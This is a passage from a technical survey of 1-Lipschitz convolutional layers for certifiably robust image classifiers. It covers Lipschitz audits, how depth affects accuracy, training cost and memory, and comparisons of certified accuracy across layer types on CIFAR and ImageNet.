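2. **Compute the norm of each convolution.** For circular padding, take the Fourier transform of the kernel at the layer's actual image size, compute the singular values at every frequency and keep the largest. For zero padding, use a frame large enough to prevent wrap-around, which gives an upper bound. For a strided layer, rearrange the pixels into channels first, or use the norm at stride 1 as an upper bound.
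3. **Check residual layers through their matrix condition**, since their weights alone do not give their Lipschitz constant. For CPL, this means confirming that the stored divisor is at least the true ‖W‖².
4. **Multiply all the constants**, including those of activations, pooling and preprocessing. Subtracting an average from the pixels changes no distances, but dividing them by 0.25 multiplies the constant by 4.
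5. **Divide every certified radius by the product**, and count again how many correct predictions pass the test radius.

If the product is 1.03, for example, an image with a margin of 0.25 has a certified radius of 0.172, which is still above the 0.141 threshold. For an image with a margin of 0.202, the radius drops from 0.143 to 0.139, which is below the threshold.

Tobler and colleagues tighten the calculation at the last layer. They multiply the constants of all earlier layers by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the final weight matrix, instead of by √2 and the final layer's norm. The resulting radius is never smaller.

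A quicker test, described in the technical appendix, can expose faults before the full audit. It feeds a batch of images through the network and measures how widely each layer's outputs spread around their average. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase this spread, because it moves no point farther from the image of the old average, and the sum of squared distances is smallest when measured from the new average. The spread increased in the published code for ECO, and power iteration confirmed that individual layers had norms other than 1. Power iteration never overestimates the norm, so an estimate above 1 proves that the norm is above 1. Passing the audit requires the full set of singular values or an upper bound, because the norm can exceed 1 even when the estimate is below 1.

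## How depth affects gradients and accuracy

The main argument for orthogonal layers concerns depth. Even slight gradient losses compound from layer to layer, so networks that preserve gradient norms should keep learning at depths where others stall. Experiments since 2021 support only part of this prediction.

### The LipConvnet experiment

Singla and Feizi tested two orthogonal layers, BCOP and SOC, in LipConvnet, a network with no separate skip connections. It has five stages, each ending in a stride-2 convolution, with MaxMin after every convolution and a dense layer at the end. They trained it for 200 epochs at eight depths. The table gives certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255.

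| Layers | BCOP, CIFAR-10 | SOC, CIFAR-10 | BCOP, CIFAR-100 | SOC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 27.8% |
| 10 | 58.5% | 60.8% | 27.8% | 29.4% |
| 15 | 57.4% | 61.3% | 26.2% | 28.8% |
| 20 | 52.1% | 61.9% | 22.5% | 29.2% |
| 25 | 49.9% | 60.2% | 16.3% | 28.6% |
| 30 | 43.4% | 59.0% | 14.0% | 28.7% |
| 35 | 41.7% | 58.4% | 10.3% | 28.3% |
| 40 | 38.9% | 54.4% | 8.7% | 28.0% |

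On CIFAR-10, SOC peaks at 20 layers and then loses 7.6 points, while BCOP loses 19.6 points between 10 and 40 layers. On CIFAR-100, SOC hardly changes and BCOP loses more than two thirds of its certified accuracy.

Orthogonality alone cannot explain this difference, because both layers are orthogonal. Every convolution added beyond 10 layers has equal input and output sizes, so it preserves the gradient norm during backpropagation, and MaxMin does too. If shrinking gradients were the only problem with deeper networks, BCOP should have kept its accuracy as well as SOC did.

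The problem must lie in the weights that training finds, because deeper BCOP networks do not lack expressive power. Beyond 10 layers, a deeper BCOP network can represent everything a shallower one can, since its extra layers can be the identity. BCOP produces the identity when its second pair of blocks undoes the first, and the extra MaxMin activations then leave their inputs unchanged because the pairs are already in order. SOC as published cannot produce the identity, since it always rotates some plane by at least 40 degrees, yet adding depth harms it less.

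Approximation errors may be part of the cause, since BCOP's inexact projectors shrink some signals and the shrinkage would compound over 40 layers. Accuracy figures alone cannot rule this out. The training settings also differed slightly, because Singla and Feizi used weight decay for SOC but not for BCOP, where it significantly reduced performance.

### Skip connections and identity starts

The gap between BCOP and SOC nearly closed in networks with skip connections. In an ordinarily trained 34-layer ResNet, BCOP reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SOC reached 94.4%, while in the 35-layer LipConvnet their ordinary accuracies were more than 10 points apart. Singla and Feizi conjecture that skip connections let the gradient flow around the convolutions. The ResNet results are only suggestive because they are for ordinary accuracy without certificates.

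The first two terms of SOC's exponential series, x + L⋆x, already act as a kind of skip connection because the first is the input itself. Xu and colleagues cite this to explain why adding a residual connection, which improved LOT, left SOC about the same or slightly worse.

Prach, Brau and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared seven layers in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024). Layers with a built-in skip connection (SOC, CPL and SLL) generally did best. AOL and LOT, which start training as the identity, came next, followed by BCOP and Cayley, which have neither property. On CIFAR-10, the best SOC and CPL networks had certified robust accuracies of 66.3% and 65.2%, compared with 61.5% for BCOP and 61.1% for Cayley.

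There are exceptions. AOL only tied with BCOP on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the best SLL network reached 30.5%, below BCOP's 31.2%. The seven layers also differ in many other ways, so the grouping is weak evidence about the effect of skip connections.

Prach and colleagues suggest that the cause is MaxMin, which reduces the variance of the signal when it alternates with layers that are not the identity. Suppose two images give a pair of channels the values (3, 1) and (1, 3). MaxMin turns both into (3, 1), so the distance between them falls from 2.83 to zero, yet the gradient at each image keeps its full length. Gradient norm preservation concerns only very small changes to an input, so a network that has this property can still map distant inputs to the same output.

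If the two channels are independent and normally distributed, one MaxMin reduces their variance by 1/π, or about 32%. Later layers cannot restore the lost variance because they never increase distances. If the next layer is the identity, the next MaxMin changes nothing because the pairs are already in order. If the next layer mixes the channels, the next MaxMin can reduce the variance again. A deep stack of random orthogonal layers can therefore bring images closer together even though every gradient keeps its length. This would fit BCOP's decline, but Prach and colleagues only presume that lost variance is the cause.

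They also looked for vanishing gradients in AOL, CPL and SLL layers, which can shrink signals, and found no evidence of vanishing. This weakens the attenuation argument but does not refute it. Their four model sizes differed in width, not depth, so they did not test whether these layers would still train well in much deeper networks. Layers such as AOL also tend to be nearly orthogonal after training, in which case they cause little attenuation.

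### Linear residual blocks

Networks can also be made deeper by keeping the skip connection and giving up exact orthogonality. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet, which was designed for GloRo training, where the loss limits the network's Lipschitz constant. This training requires a tight bound on each block's Lipschitz constant, which is difficult to get for ordinary residual blocks.

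An ordinary block computes x + g(x), where g contains two or three convolutions with activations between them. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 + K. The block reaches this bound only if a change in x and the resulting change in g(x) point in the same direction. If they are perpendicular, the block stretches the change in x by at most √(1 + K²). For K = 0.5, these factors are 1.5 and about 1.12, which compound over 12 blocks to about 130 and 3.8.

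Hu and colleagues argue that the bound is probably loose because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other. This argument is only a heuristic, since a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction and training does not choose directions at random.

LiResNet uses a single convolution in the branch, so the block is x + Conv(x), which is itself a convolution. Its kernel is the branch kernel with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. For example, the one-channel branch [0.1, −0.3, 0.1] has norm 0.5, so adding the Lipschitz constants of the identity and the branch gives a bound of 1.5. The merged kernel, [0.1, 0.7, 0.1], has a norm of only 0.9. LiResNet estimates the merged kernel's norm by power iteration and applies MaxMin after each block.

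The block also divides the branch by √L, where L is the number of blocks, which keeps each block of a deep network closer to the identity. Hu and colleagues compared three kinds of block, all with 256 channels and the same loss. The table gives certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255.

| Blocks | Plain convolution | Ordinary residual | Linear residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
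| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

A linear residual block can represent the same convolutions as a plain layer. The difference between those two columns therefore comes from training, and it is the clearest evidence that the skip connection helps deep certified networks.

A kernel close to the identity has singular values close to 1, so it largely preserves gradients. A random kernel has widely spread singular values, and when training limits the largest, the smaller ones can shrink gradients severely. The near-identity kernel also avoids repeated folding by MaxMin. Both effects would favor the linear residual block, so better performance from that block does not show which effect is responsible.

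A skip connection alone is not enough to maintain accuracy in a deep network. When Hu and colleagues put SLL layers, which also have a skip connection, into a LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.9% to 59.5%.

Even with linear residual blocks, extra depth soon stopped helping. On CIFAR-10, going from 6 to 30 blocks raised certified robust accuracy from 65.5% to 66.9%, and 36 blocks gave no further gain. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, accuracy peaked at 30.7% with 24 blocks and was 30.4% with 36. Width gave steadier gains. Each doubling from 64 to 512 channels improved a 12-block network, raising its certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.6% to 66.9% overall.

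### What residual networks can represent

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can, in principle, approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any error tolerance, some such network stays within that tolerance of the function on the whole set, so the networks are dense among these functions. They consist of residual layers like CPL's, with ReLU and steps of any size up to CPL's, and a linear map before and after the layers.

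One proof relies on the layers' ability to sort pairs of numbers, which gives the maximum and minimum of each pair, because every piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions. The theorem allows both width and depth to grow without limit.

A second theorem fixes the width at d + 3 for an input of d numbers, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image, and increases only the depth. The network carries a copy of the image from layer to layer, computes one linear piece at a time from that copy, and keeps a running maximum. Depth can replace width, but the construction needs roughly one layer per linear piece.

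Neither theorem shows that gradient descent would find suitable weights or that an accurate image classifier needs only a manageable number of pieces.

The theorems also do not fully apply to the networks used in practice. The first places no separate limit on the norm of the initial linear map, but practical networks restrict it to 1, a case the proof does not cover. The second requires specially constrained linear maps between the residual layers. Classifiers also have one output per class, and for several outputs the paper proves density only for a family that includes networks with Lipschitz constants above 1. Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown.

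Brau and colleagues read the first theorem as evidence that the residual term does more than help optimization. But the theorem cannot explain BCOP's decline in LipConvnet, because the deeper networks could represent the shallower ones.

### Depth and width in LipNeXt

LipNeXt, whose optimizer keeps its weight matrices orthogonal, trains at 128 layers without additive skip connections. In 2026, Hu and colleagues varied its depth and width on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measured certified robust accuracy at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual CIFAR-10 radius. With the width fixed at 2,048 channels, this accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 24.7% with 16, 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128.

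A network can therefore be deep without an explicit skip connection. LipNeXt's shift operation is similar to one, since it leaves three quarters of the mixed channels in place, but a freely trainable orthogonal matrix follows it in every block. No run tested a version with layers that shrink gradients, so the results do not show how much LipNeXt's depth depends on gradient preservation.

Adding parameters gave a larger gain when they widened the network than when the same number deepened it. The table starts from the network with 32 layers and 2,048 channels, which reached 26.2%.

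| Parameters | Added through depth | Added through width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 26.9% (64 layers) | 28.2% (2,896 channels) |
| 4 times | 26.8% (128 layers) | 30.0% (4,096 channels) |

In a third set of runs, Hu and colleagues varied the depth and adjusted the width to keep the total at about a billion parameters. Certified robust accuracy was 28.6% with 8 layers, 29.2% with 16, 30.0% with 32, 29.6% with 64 and 28.9% with 128. It was highest with 32 layers, but the results spanned only 1.4 points.

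The results for the deepest network, which has 128 layers and 2,048 channels, are inconsistent. It appears in both the fixed-width and the fixed-parameter runs, with an accuracy of 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. If the higher figure is correct, accuracy was still rising with depth at 128 layers. Even then, the wider 32-layer network with the same number of parameters did better, at 30.0%.

Beyond about 32 layers, LipNeXt gains more from using extra parameters to widen the network than to deepen it. This now limits its depth more than training difficulty does. Networks whose layers have small norm errors have an additional limit, because each added layer loosens the certificate.

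Small training sets also limit the benefit of larger networks. As Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt on the CIFAR datasets, its ordinary accuracy kept rising but its certified robust accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to overfitting and countered it by adding synthetic images to the training set. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5%, so steady gains require exponentially more images.

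## Training time, inference time and memory

A 1-Lipschitz layer transforms every image in a batch, as any layer does, but it also converts its trainable parameters into weights that meet the Lipschitz constraint. The amount of computation in this conversion doesn't depend on the batch size, but training has to repeat it for every batch because each update changes the parameters. After training, a program can do the conversion once and store the weights, so a layer that is slow to train can be as fast as an ordinary convolution at inference.

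### Operation and memory counts

Prach and colleagues counted both kinds of work for seven layers. The table gives the leading terms for one forward pass in training, on a batch of b images with n×n pixels and c channels. The backward pass only adds a constant factor. The memory columns count the intermediate results that training keeps for the backward pass. The table uses three abbreviations:

- C = bn²c²k², the multiplications in an ordinary k×k convolution;
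- M = bn²c, the numbers in the batch;
- P = c²k², the weights in the kernel.

The letter t stands for the number of iterations or series terms.

| Layer | Work on inputs | Memory for inputs | Work on weights | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | C | M | none | P |
| AOL | C | M | c³k⁴ | 5P |
| BCOP | C | M | c³kt + c³k³ | c²kt + c²k³ |
| Cayley | bn²c² | 2.5M | n²c³ | 1.5n²c² |
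| CPL | 2C | 3M | n²c²k² | P + n²c |
| LOT | bn²c² | 3M | 4n²c³t | 4n²c²t |
| SLL | 2C | 3M | c³k⁴ | 5P |
| SOC | tC | tM | c²k²t | P |

AOL and BCOP each apply one ordinary convolution. AOL computes its scaling factors by convolving the kernel with itself. This pairs each of the k² kernel positions with every other, which gives the factor k⁴. BCOP orthogonalizes 2k − 1 matrices, each in t Björck steps. Merging its blocks then adds the k³ term.

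CPL and SLL layers each apply two convolutions, one before the activation and one after. SLL also computes AOL's scaling factors, while CPL runs a power iteration that takes about as much computation as convolving one extra image. SOC does little processing of its weights but applies five convolutions per layer during training.

Cayley and LOT use one c×c matrix per frequency, so the number of matrices depends on image size instead of kernel size. Cayley orthogonalizes each matrix with one inverse, while LOT uses ten Newton steps, each with about four matrix products.

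### A worked example

The table assumes a layer with 256 channels, 32×32 images, a 3×3 kernel and a batch size of 128, with 20 Björck steps for BCOP and 10 Newton steps for LOT.

| Layer | Multiplications on inputs (billions) | On weights (billions) | Numbers stored for weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 0 | 0.6 |
| AOL | 77 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| BCOP | 77 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Cayley | 8.6 | 17 | 101 |
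| CPL | 155 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| LOT | 8.6 | 687 | 2,684 |
| SLL | 155 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| SOC | 387 | under 0.1 | 0.6 |

Cayley stores about 10⁸ complex numbers for a kernel of 0.6 million weights. They make up the transformed kernel, the inverses and the final matrices, each with about n²c²/2 entries. A complex number takes twice the memory of a real one.

By this count, Cayley needs a third as many multiplications as an ordinary convolution, yet it trains far more slowly. One complex multiplication takes several real ones, and graphics processors (GPUs) handle convolutions more efficiently than matrix inverses. Prach and colleagues also point out that PyTorch computes small convolutions with Winograd's algorithm, which can be up to 2.5 times faster.

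Computing AOL's scaling factors takes ck²/(bn²) times as much work as an ordinary convolution. This ratio is under 2% in this example, but 4.5 in a late layer with 1,024 channels and 4×4 images. For Cayley, the ratio is c/(bk²), which is 22% in this example and does not depend on image size. With 3×3 kernels, AOL's operation count for the weights is higher than Cayley's on images smaller than 9×9.

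### Measured training times

The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* lists how many epochs each network completes in two hours on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Dividing two hours by that number gives the time per epoch on CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 256. The four networks have about 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100 million parameters (fewer for BCOP), and each is twice as wide as the one before.

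| Layer | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 9 | 9 | 20 | 87 |
| BCOP | 57 | 58 | 77 | 300 |
| Cayley | 20 | 34 | 103 | 424 |
| CPL | 9 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
| LOT | 32 | 106 | 655 | out of memory |
| SLL | 10 | 10 | 20 | 91 |
| SOC | 19 | 21 | 36 | 94 |

These times grow much more slowly than the operation counts do. The large network is eight times as wide as the extra-small one, so work proportional to c² grows 64-fold and work proportional to c³ grows 512-fold. CPL's time grows about 4-fold, AOL's 10-fold and Cayley's 21-fold.

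Prach and colleagues attribute this to parallelism and overhead. A GPU does thousands of multiplications at once, so a small layer leaves much capacity idle that a wider one can use. Activations, parameter updates and other operations also take time that grows little with width. For the same reasons, SOC, with five convolutions, takes only about three times as long as an ordinary network, and CPL, with two, is only slightly slower than an ordinary network.

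BCOP seems to have a large fixed overhead, since doubling the width from extra small to small adds only one second. This is consistent with the nested loops in the original code. For AOL and SLL, the c³ term becomes noticeable in the large network, where both take more than twice as long as CPL.

### Where memory runs out

The large LOT network did not fit in 80 GB of memory. Each stage of this architecture halves the image width n and doubles the number of channels c, so n²c² is about 16.8 million in each of the 25 main convolutions. LOT stores 40n²c² complex numbers per layer, or about 17 billion in total, which take 134 GB at eight bytes each.

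A smaller batch does not help, because this memory holds weights rather than images. Prach and colleagues could fit the network in memory by cutting the Newton steps from ten to two, but its accuracy was then too low to be comparable with that of the other layers.

Inference takes much less memory than training because no backward pass follows. According to the technical appendix, AOL, BCOP, CPL, SLL and SOC need the same amount as an ordinary convolution. Cayley and LOT still store their weights by frequency. In the worked example, Cayley stores 34 million numbers and LOT stores 67 million, compared with 0.6 million for an ordinary convolution.

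### Inference speed

Once their weights are computed and stored, AOL and BCOP run exactly as fast as ordinary convolutions. CPL and SLL still need two convolutions per layer, and SOC needs more than twice as many in evaluation as in training because it uses more terms of its series. In Prach and colleagues' tests, Cayley was about as fast as CPL and about twice as fast as LOT, whose code uses a complex Fourier transform where a real one would suffice.

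These speeds depend on the program storing the weights. The original Cayley code recomputed them for every batch, even at inference, so Prach and colleagues had to add caching.

### AOC and larger images

The comparison on CIFAR-10 favors layers whose cost grows with image size. In 2025, *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* tested orthogonal layers in a 34-layer ResNet on 224×224 images, the usual size for ImageNet. These are the results for a batch of 128:

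| Layer | Training time per batch | Training memory | Test time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 137 ms | 4.7 GB | 50 ms |
| AOC | 239 ms | 5.3 GB | 53 ms |
| BCOP | 389 ms | 8.6 GB | 62 ms |
| Cayley | 584 ms | 19.0 GB | 247 ms |
| SOC | 664 ms | 12.8 GB | 429 ms |

SOC trained about three times as fast as BCOP in the smallest CIFAR-10 networks, but it is much slower here, taking 4.9 times as long as an ordinary convolution in training and 8.6 times as long in testing. These ratios are much closer to what its operation counts predict than the CIFAR-10 ratios were, presumably because large images use the GPU more fully. Cayley's test time may include recomputing its weights, since the test used that layer's default settings.

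The paper reports results for batch sizes that double until each method runs out of memory. It has no results for SOC or Cayley beyond 128, which implies that both ran out of memory at 256.

AOC's relative overhead shrinks as batch size grows. Training took 75% longer than with ordinary convolutions at a batch size of 128, 25% longer at 256 and 13% longer at 512. The extra time per batch was 102, 70 and 72 milliseconds, so it did not grow with batch size. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also recommends large batches to reduce the relative overhead of constrained layers.

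BCOP's extra time rose from 252 to 566 milliseconds over the same range, so part of its overhead comes from processing images, probably because it emulates stride.

The often-quoted slowdown of about 10% for AOC applies only to large batches. Boissin and colleagues state in their description of Orthogonium that the slowdown is at most 13% at a batch size of 256, but the published measurements show 13% at a batch size of 512. The slowdown at 512 was 21% when AOC built both of its kernels even where one is enough.

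The ordinary network in this test used circular padding so that the comparison would measure only the time spent constructing the weights. Someone switching from a network with zero padding might see a larger slowdown.

### Low precision and training speeds in 2026

Modern GPUs are fastest with 16-bit numbers, but Fourier-domain layers cannot easily use them. Hu and colleagues explain that these layers need complex arithmetic in both the forward and backward passes. For complex numbers, mainstream software supports training only with 32-bit real and imaginary parts, so each entry takes 64 bits of memory.

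BRO also needs complex numbers, although it requires much less computation on its weights than the other Fourier-domain layers. Building its matrix at one frequency takes about c²r multiplications instead of c³, or about an eighth as many with the usual choice of r = c/8. Lai and colleagues measured substantially lower training time and memory use for BRO than for LOT.

LiResNet has a different precision problem. Training it in bfloat16 occasionally produced numbers too large for the computation, so Hu and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic. LipNeXt, which needs only real matrix products and shifts, has neither problem.

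They timed all three networks on ImageNet, using a machine with eight H100 GPUs:

| Network | Parameters | Arithmetic | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 32-bit | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | complex, 32-bit parts | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | bfloat16 | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | bfloat16 | 17.8 |

The largest network ran on two such machines, and its time is scaled to one machine. The smaller LipNeXt has nearly 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes 15% less time per epoch. The networks differ in architecture and optimizer as well as numerical precision, so the comparison does not show how much of the speedup comes from lower precision.

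### Choosing a layer for a given limit

AOL, BCOP and AOC are the best choices for fast inference because each reduces to a single ordinary kernel. SOC is the worst layer in the ResNet test.

AOL needs the least training memory. The layer in the worked example stores about 37 million numbers (inputs and weights combined) with AOL, 39 million with BCOP, 102 million with CPL and 168 million with SOC. Cayley stores 185 million and LOT 2.8 billion, many of them complex. Reducing the batch size helps most with CPL and SOC, because images take up nearly all their memory.

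Memory limits can also force a network to train on small batches, so that processing the weights takes up a larger share of the computation. CPL suits this case because its power iteration still takes little compute.

AOL, BCOP and AOC have an advantage on large images because the computation on their weights doesn't grow with image size, while the convolution does. CPL also scales well, since it takes about two convolutions at any resolution. On 256×256 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, medium-sized AOL and CPL networks completed 108 epochs in two hours, compared with 68 for SOC, 51 for BCOP and 47 for Cayley. Loading the images took much of that time, so the layers themselves differ in speed by more than the epoch counts do.

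## Certified accuracy compared

Certified accuracy is harder to compare across layers than speed. Each published score is for a whole network and also depends on that network's size, loss, training data and training time, so a higher score does not necessarily mean the layer is better.

### What published scores mix together

The table lists CIFAR-10 results for seven networks trained without generated images. Hu and colleagues collected these results for comparison with LipNeXt. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at three radii.

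| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| LOT | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
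| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |

The networks differ in size by a factor of 13, and more parameters do not reliably improve certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters reached 23.2% at radius 36/255, while a Sandwich network with 39 million reached 24.7%. Hu and colleagues warn in their 2024 work on Cholesky orthogonalization that when a new method comes with a larger network, it is unclear whether the method or the network's size produced the gain.

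The order also changes with the radius. LiResNet leads by five points at 36/255, but AOL leads at 108/255 with 49.0%, despite having the lowest ordinary accuracy in the table. Certifying an image at 108/255 requires a margin of about 0.6, three times what 36/255 requires. The AOL network classifies fewer images correctly than the others but reaches that larger margin on more of them.

The loss probably explains much of this. Prach and Lampert introduced AOL together with a version of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, that has two extra settings. It subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature t. With two classes and a margin M, the loss pushes the margin upwards with strength

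1 / (1 + e^((M − m)/t)).

For an image whose margin exceeds the offset by 0.5, the push is 0.12 at t = 0.25 and 0.38 at t = 1. A higher temperature therefore keeps enlarging margins that are already big enough for a small radius. Brau and colleagues write that this raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

Lai and colleagues trained the same ten-layer BRO network on CIFAR-10 with plain cross-entropy and with their logit annealing loss. The annealing loss raised certified robust accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%. It keeps the offset and temperature and multiplies the result by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class after both adjustments. Images with large margins then have little influence on training, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

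Published tables also give conflicting figures. In 2024, Hu and colleagues listed the SLL network at 51.3% certified accuracy for radius 108/255, which would put it ahead of AOL. Tables from 2025 and 2026 give 47.1%, with the same ordinary accuracy of 73.3%. The figure may have dropped because the error in SLL's code was corrected.

A low certified score at a large radius can also come from a loose certificate. Lai and colleagues attacked a medium-sized CIFAR-10 version of BRONet with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. At 36/255, the network had a certified robust accuracy of 69.9% and classified 76.1% of images correctly under attack. At 108/255, the two figures were 40.4% and 62.6%. The true robust accuracy lies between them, so the certified score at the larger radius may be up to 22 points too low.

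### Seven layers with equal training time

In their 2024 comparison, Prach and colleagues removed most of these differences. They put seven types of layer into the same convolutional architecture at four sizes and trained the networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette. Every network used the MaxMin activation. CPL and SLL layers already contain an activation, but they did better in preliminary tests with MaxMin after them.

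All networks used the AOL loss with a temperature of 0.25 and an offset of 0.40, which is twice the margin needed for certification at 36/255, to allow for smaller margins on new images. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, Prach and colleagues tried 16 random choices of learning rate and weight decay. They kept the one with the highest certified robust accuracy at 36/255 on a held-out tenth of the training images. They then trained each network for a fixed time (2, 10 or 24 hours) on one A100 GPU.

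The table gives certified robust accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours, for the best size of each layer.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |
| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | no result |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
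| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |

SOC is best on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. The Imagenette scores are high partly because the task is easier. It has only ten classes, and a 256×256 image has 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image, so a perturbation of the same length, spread evenly, changes each pixel by only an eighth as much.

The CIFAR-10 ranking differs sharply from the published one. Among the six layers in both tables, SOC moves from fifth place to first, and SLL drops from first to fourth. Only Cayley, CPL and LOT keep their places.

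Giving every network the same training time favors layers that train quickly, especially at larger sizes. At the speeds given in the previous section, 24 hours on CIFAR-10 is enough for about 6,200 epochs with a medium-sized CPL network, 2,400 with SOC and 130 with LOT. The medium LOT network reached 58.7%, while the small one, which had time for about 800 epochs, reached 64.6%. A larger LOT network might do better with more time. The result also depends on the code, because a faster implementation of BCOP would complete more epochs in the same time.

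Faster layers did not always rank higher, however. SOC beat CPL on CIFAR-10 despite training for fewer than half as many epochs, and BCOP came second on Imagenette although it trains about half as fast as CPL there. Prach and colleagues suggest that layers with an explicit kernel suit high-resolution images. They recommend CPL overall when speed and memory are also considered, and SOC when computing resources are plentiful.

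The comparison should be read with some caution. On Tiny ImageNet, Cayley's best result is higher than those of BCOP and SLL, although Prach and colleagues write that the other methods consistently outperformed it. One BCOP network on Imagenette ended at 9.8%, about the level of guessing, and the small CPL network on CIFAR-100 ran into numerical errors. The tuning targeted a single radius, so the ranking could be different at 108/255.

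### Swapping the layer in a stronger network

The networks in that comparison are modest by current standards. Lai and colleagues (2025) instead compared seven versions of LiResNet with different layers, trained with their annealing loss and millions of generated images. One version keeps LiResNet's ordinary convolutions, whose norms the loss limits during training. Another uses a convolutional form of Cholesky orthogonalization, applied separately at each frequency.

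| Layer | Number of swapped layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 million | 76.4% | 52.2% | 47.6% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 million | 76.6% | 53.3% | 47.4% |
| SLL | 12 | 83 million | 76.8% | 53.3% | 47.6% |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 million | 77.7% | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| Regularized | 12 | 83 million | 78.1% | 54.2% | 48.9% |
| SOC | 12 | 83 million | 78.2% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
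| BRO | 12 | 68 million | 78.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, the seven networks' certified accuracies are within 1.9 points of one another. BRO leads SOC by 0.1 points, or ten of the 10,000 test images. At 108/255, every network beats AOL's published 49.0%, and all have an ordinary accuracy of at least 85.4%. AOL therefore leads at that radius only among networks trained without generated images.

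Lai and colleagues swapped the backbone, the stack of convolutions, but did not always give it the same number of layers. LOT, Cayley and Cholesky needed so much memory that they got two or six layers instead of twelve. Having fewer layers puts them at a disadvantage, and Cayley's 77.7% with six layers is a strong result.

The test also makes differences between layers harder to see, because most of each network stayed the same. A 3×3 kernel with 512 input and output channels has 2.4 million weights, so twelve of them account for about 28 million of the 83 million parameters. The other 55 million are in parts common to all seven networks, mainly large dense layers. In the LOT network, the swapped layers hold about 8% of the parameters. Lai and colleagues also used the same loss settings for every layer, while Prach and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each one.

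Even so, the result for SLL suggests that the rest of the network and its training matter more than the choice of convolutional layer. Replacing LiResNet's convolutions with SLL layers lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.4 points in the 2023 test, but by only 1.3 points in the newer one. The newer networks had more dense layers and were trained with a different loss and far more images.

Lai and colleagues also compared three layers at equal depth and width, in ten-layer LipConvnets with the annealing loss and no generated images. These are the certified robust accuracies on CIFAR-100 at 36/255:

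| Initial channels | SOC | LOT | BRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 34.7% | 35.5% | 35.4% |
| 48 | 34.9% | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| 64 | 35.5% | 36.1% | 36.7% |

Here LOT beats SOC at every width, but SOC beat LOT by 2.4 points on the same dataset in the equal-time comparison. LOT's longer training time here may explain the reversal. Every LipConvnet trained for 200 epochs, and at the largest width each epoch took almost six times as long with LOT as with SOC.

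In the table, moving from SOC to BRO adds 0.7 to 1.3 points, about as much as doubling the width, which adds 0.6 to 1.3. In the same networks, replacing the loss previously used for LipConvnets with the annealing loss adds up to 1.1 points.

Lai and colleagues give a similar breakdown for ImageNet at 36/255. Starting from LiResNet at 35.3%, they gained 1.3 points from the annealing loss, then 0.5 from replacing a trainable downsampling layer with norm-preserving pooling, and finally 0.5 from BRO layers, reaching 37.6%. They made the changes in only one order, and another order could divide the gain differently.

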